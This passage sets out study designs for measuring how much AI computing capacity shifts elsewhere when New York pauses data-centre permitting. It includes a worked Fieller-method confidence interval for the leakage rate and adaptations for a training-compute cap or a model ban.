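Researchers could follow the data centre that TeraWulf has planned in Lansing, which the order will affect, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026). If TeraWulf later expands in another state, researchers would check whether the expansion was planned before July 14 and whether it serves the customer that Lansing would have served. Company announcements may not include these details, so researchers would need confidential interviews or contracts. The order also requires a state agency to form a working group on connecting data centres to the grid, and this information could be collected there.

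It can also be difficult to decide which projects the order covers. Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, found that a Bitcoin mine that wants to become a data centre was in the queue for an extra 200 megawatts of power. The state's environmental department would not say whether the pause applied, and said it had received no new application for the change. A study should calculate its results with and without this project. If the mine converts the power it already uses, New York would gain AI computing without adding any megawatts, and only the second unit would show that gain.

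Project tracing gives a minimum estimate of leakage, because it misses capacity that other companies build with the chips or customers New York lost. The comparison of developers within each state would capture some of that capacity. Neither method would detect a small effect spread across the world, so the result should be labelled as leakage within the United States.

The study should report results for the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, in both megawatts and megawatt-years. If Governor Hochul signs the legislature's data center bill, researchers could no longer separate the effects of the order from those of the new law, and should report their combined effect from the date she signs. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026, that the bill was on its way to her. Its requirements start at 1, 5 or 20 megawatts, depending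 on the provision.

The leakage rate needs a range that reflects uncertainty in both the reduction and the increase elsewhere. Suppose the study finds a reduction of 300 megawatts in New York, with a 90% range of 100 to 500, and an increase elsewhere of 150 megawatts, with a 90% range of −50 to 350. The central leakage rate is 150 divided by 300, or 0.5. Dividing both ends of the increase's range by the smallest reduction, 100, gives −0.5 to 3.5, which is too wide because both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. Dividing them by 300 gives −0.17 to 1.17, which is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the reduction.

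Fieller's method avoids both mistakes by testing possible leakage rates one at a time. If the true rate is L, the increase minus L times the reduction should be zero, apart from error. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for this difference is 200 × √(1 + L²) megawatts. For a rate of 1, the difference is 150 − 300 = −150 and the margin is 283, so that rate is consistent with the data. For a rate of 2, the difference is −450 and the margin is 447, so that rate is just ruled out. The 90% range, which contains every rate not ruled out, is −0.18 to 1.98.

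Such a result wouldn't show whether New York's pause reduced computing nationally, but it would rule out claims that the pause added three times as much capacity elsewhere as New York lost. The range would probably be wider in practice, because the errors in the two estimates aren't independent. If researchers overestimate how fast data centres would have grown everywhere without the pause, they overestimate the reduction in New York and underestimate the increase elsewhere.

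If the reduction is too small to give a usable leakage rate, the study can still report the net reduction, because calculating it involves no division. In this example, the net reduction is 150 megawatts, with a range of −133 to 433.

### Changes for a training cap or a model ban

A cap on training computation applies to a few developers, each of which might do only a handful of large runs a year, so comparing states would reveal little. Researchers would instead follow each developer's runs wherever they take place, and compare developers under the cap with similar ones outside it. They would need confidential records from developers or cloud providers, because public databases don't show where a run took place.

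Choosing the unit of measurement would take more thought for a cap on training runs than for a construction freeze. Suppose a country forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and a developer had planned two runs of 4 × 10^26 there. It moves one abroad and uses its chips at home for four runs of 10^26, which the cap allows. If we count only runs above the cap, the home total falls by 8 × 10^26 and the foreign total rises by 4 × 10^26, so leakage is 0.5. If we count all training, the home total falls by only 4 × 10^26, so leakage is 1. The first figure suits a policy meant to limit the most capable models, and the second suits one meant to limit total computing.

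Researchers would need weeks rather than years to study a ban on a model, because users can switch within minutes. They would count queries by the user's true location, and their most important preparation would be to recruit a browsing panel before the ban. Neighbouring countries would make better comparisons than they do for data centres, because a ban across the border gives their residents little reason to change what they use.

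Their traffic statistics could still mislead. If 50,000 people in the banned country connect through servers in a neighbouring country, the neighbour appears to gain 50,000 users. An analyst relying on those figures would make the same mistake as with states A and B, though this time nobody has moved. Using the browsing panel would avoid that mistake.
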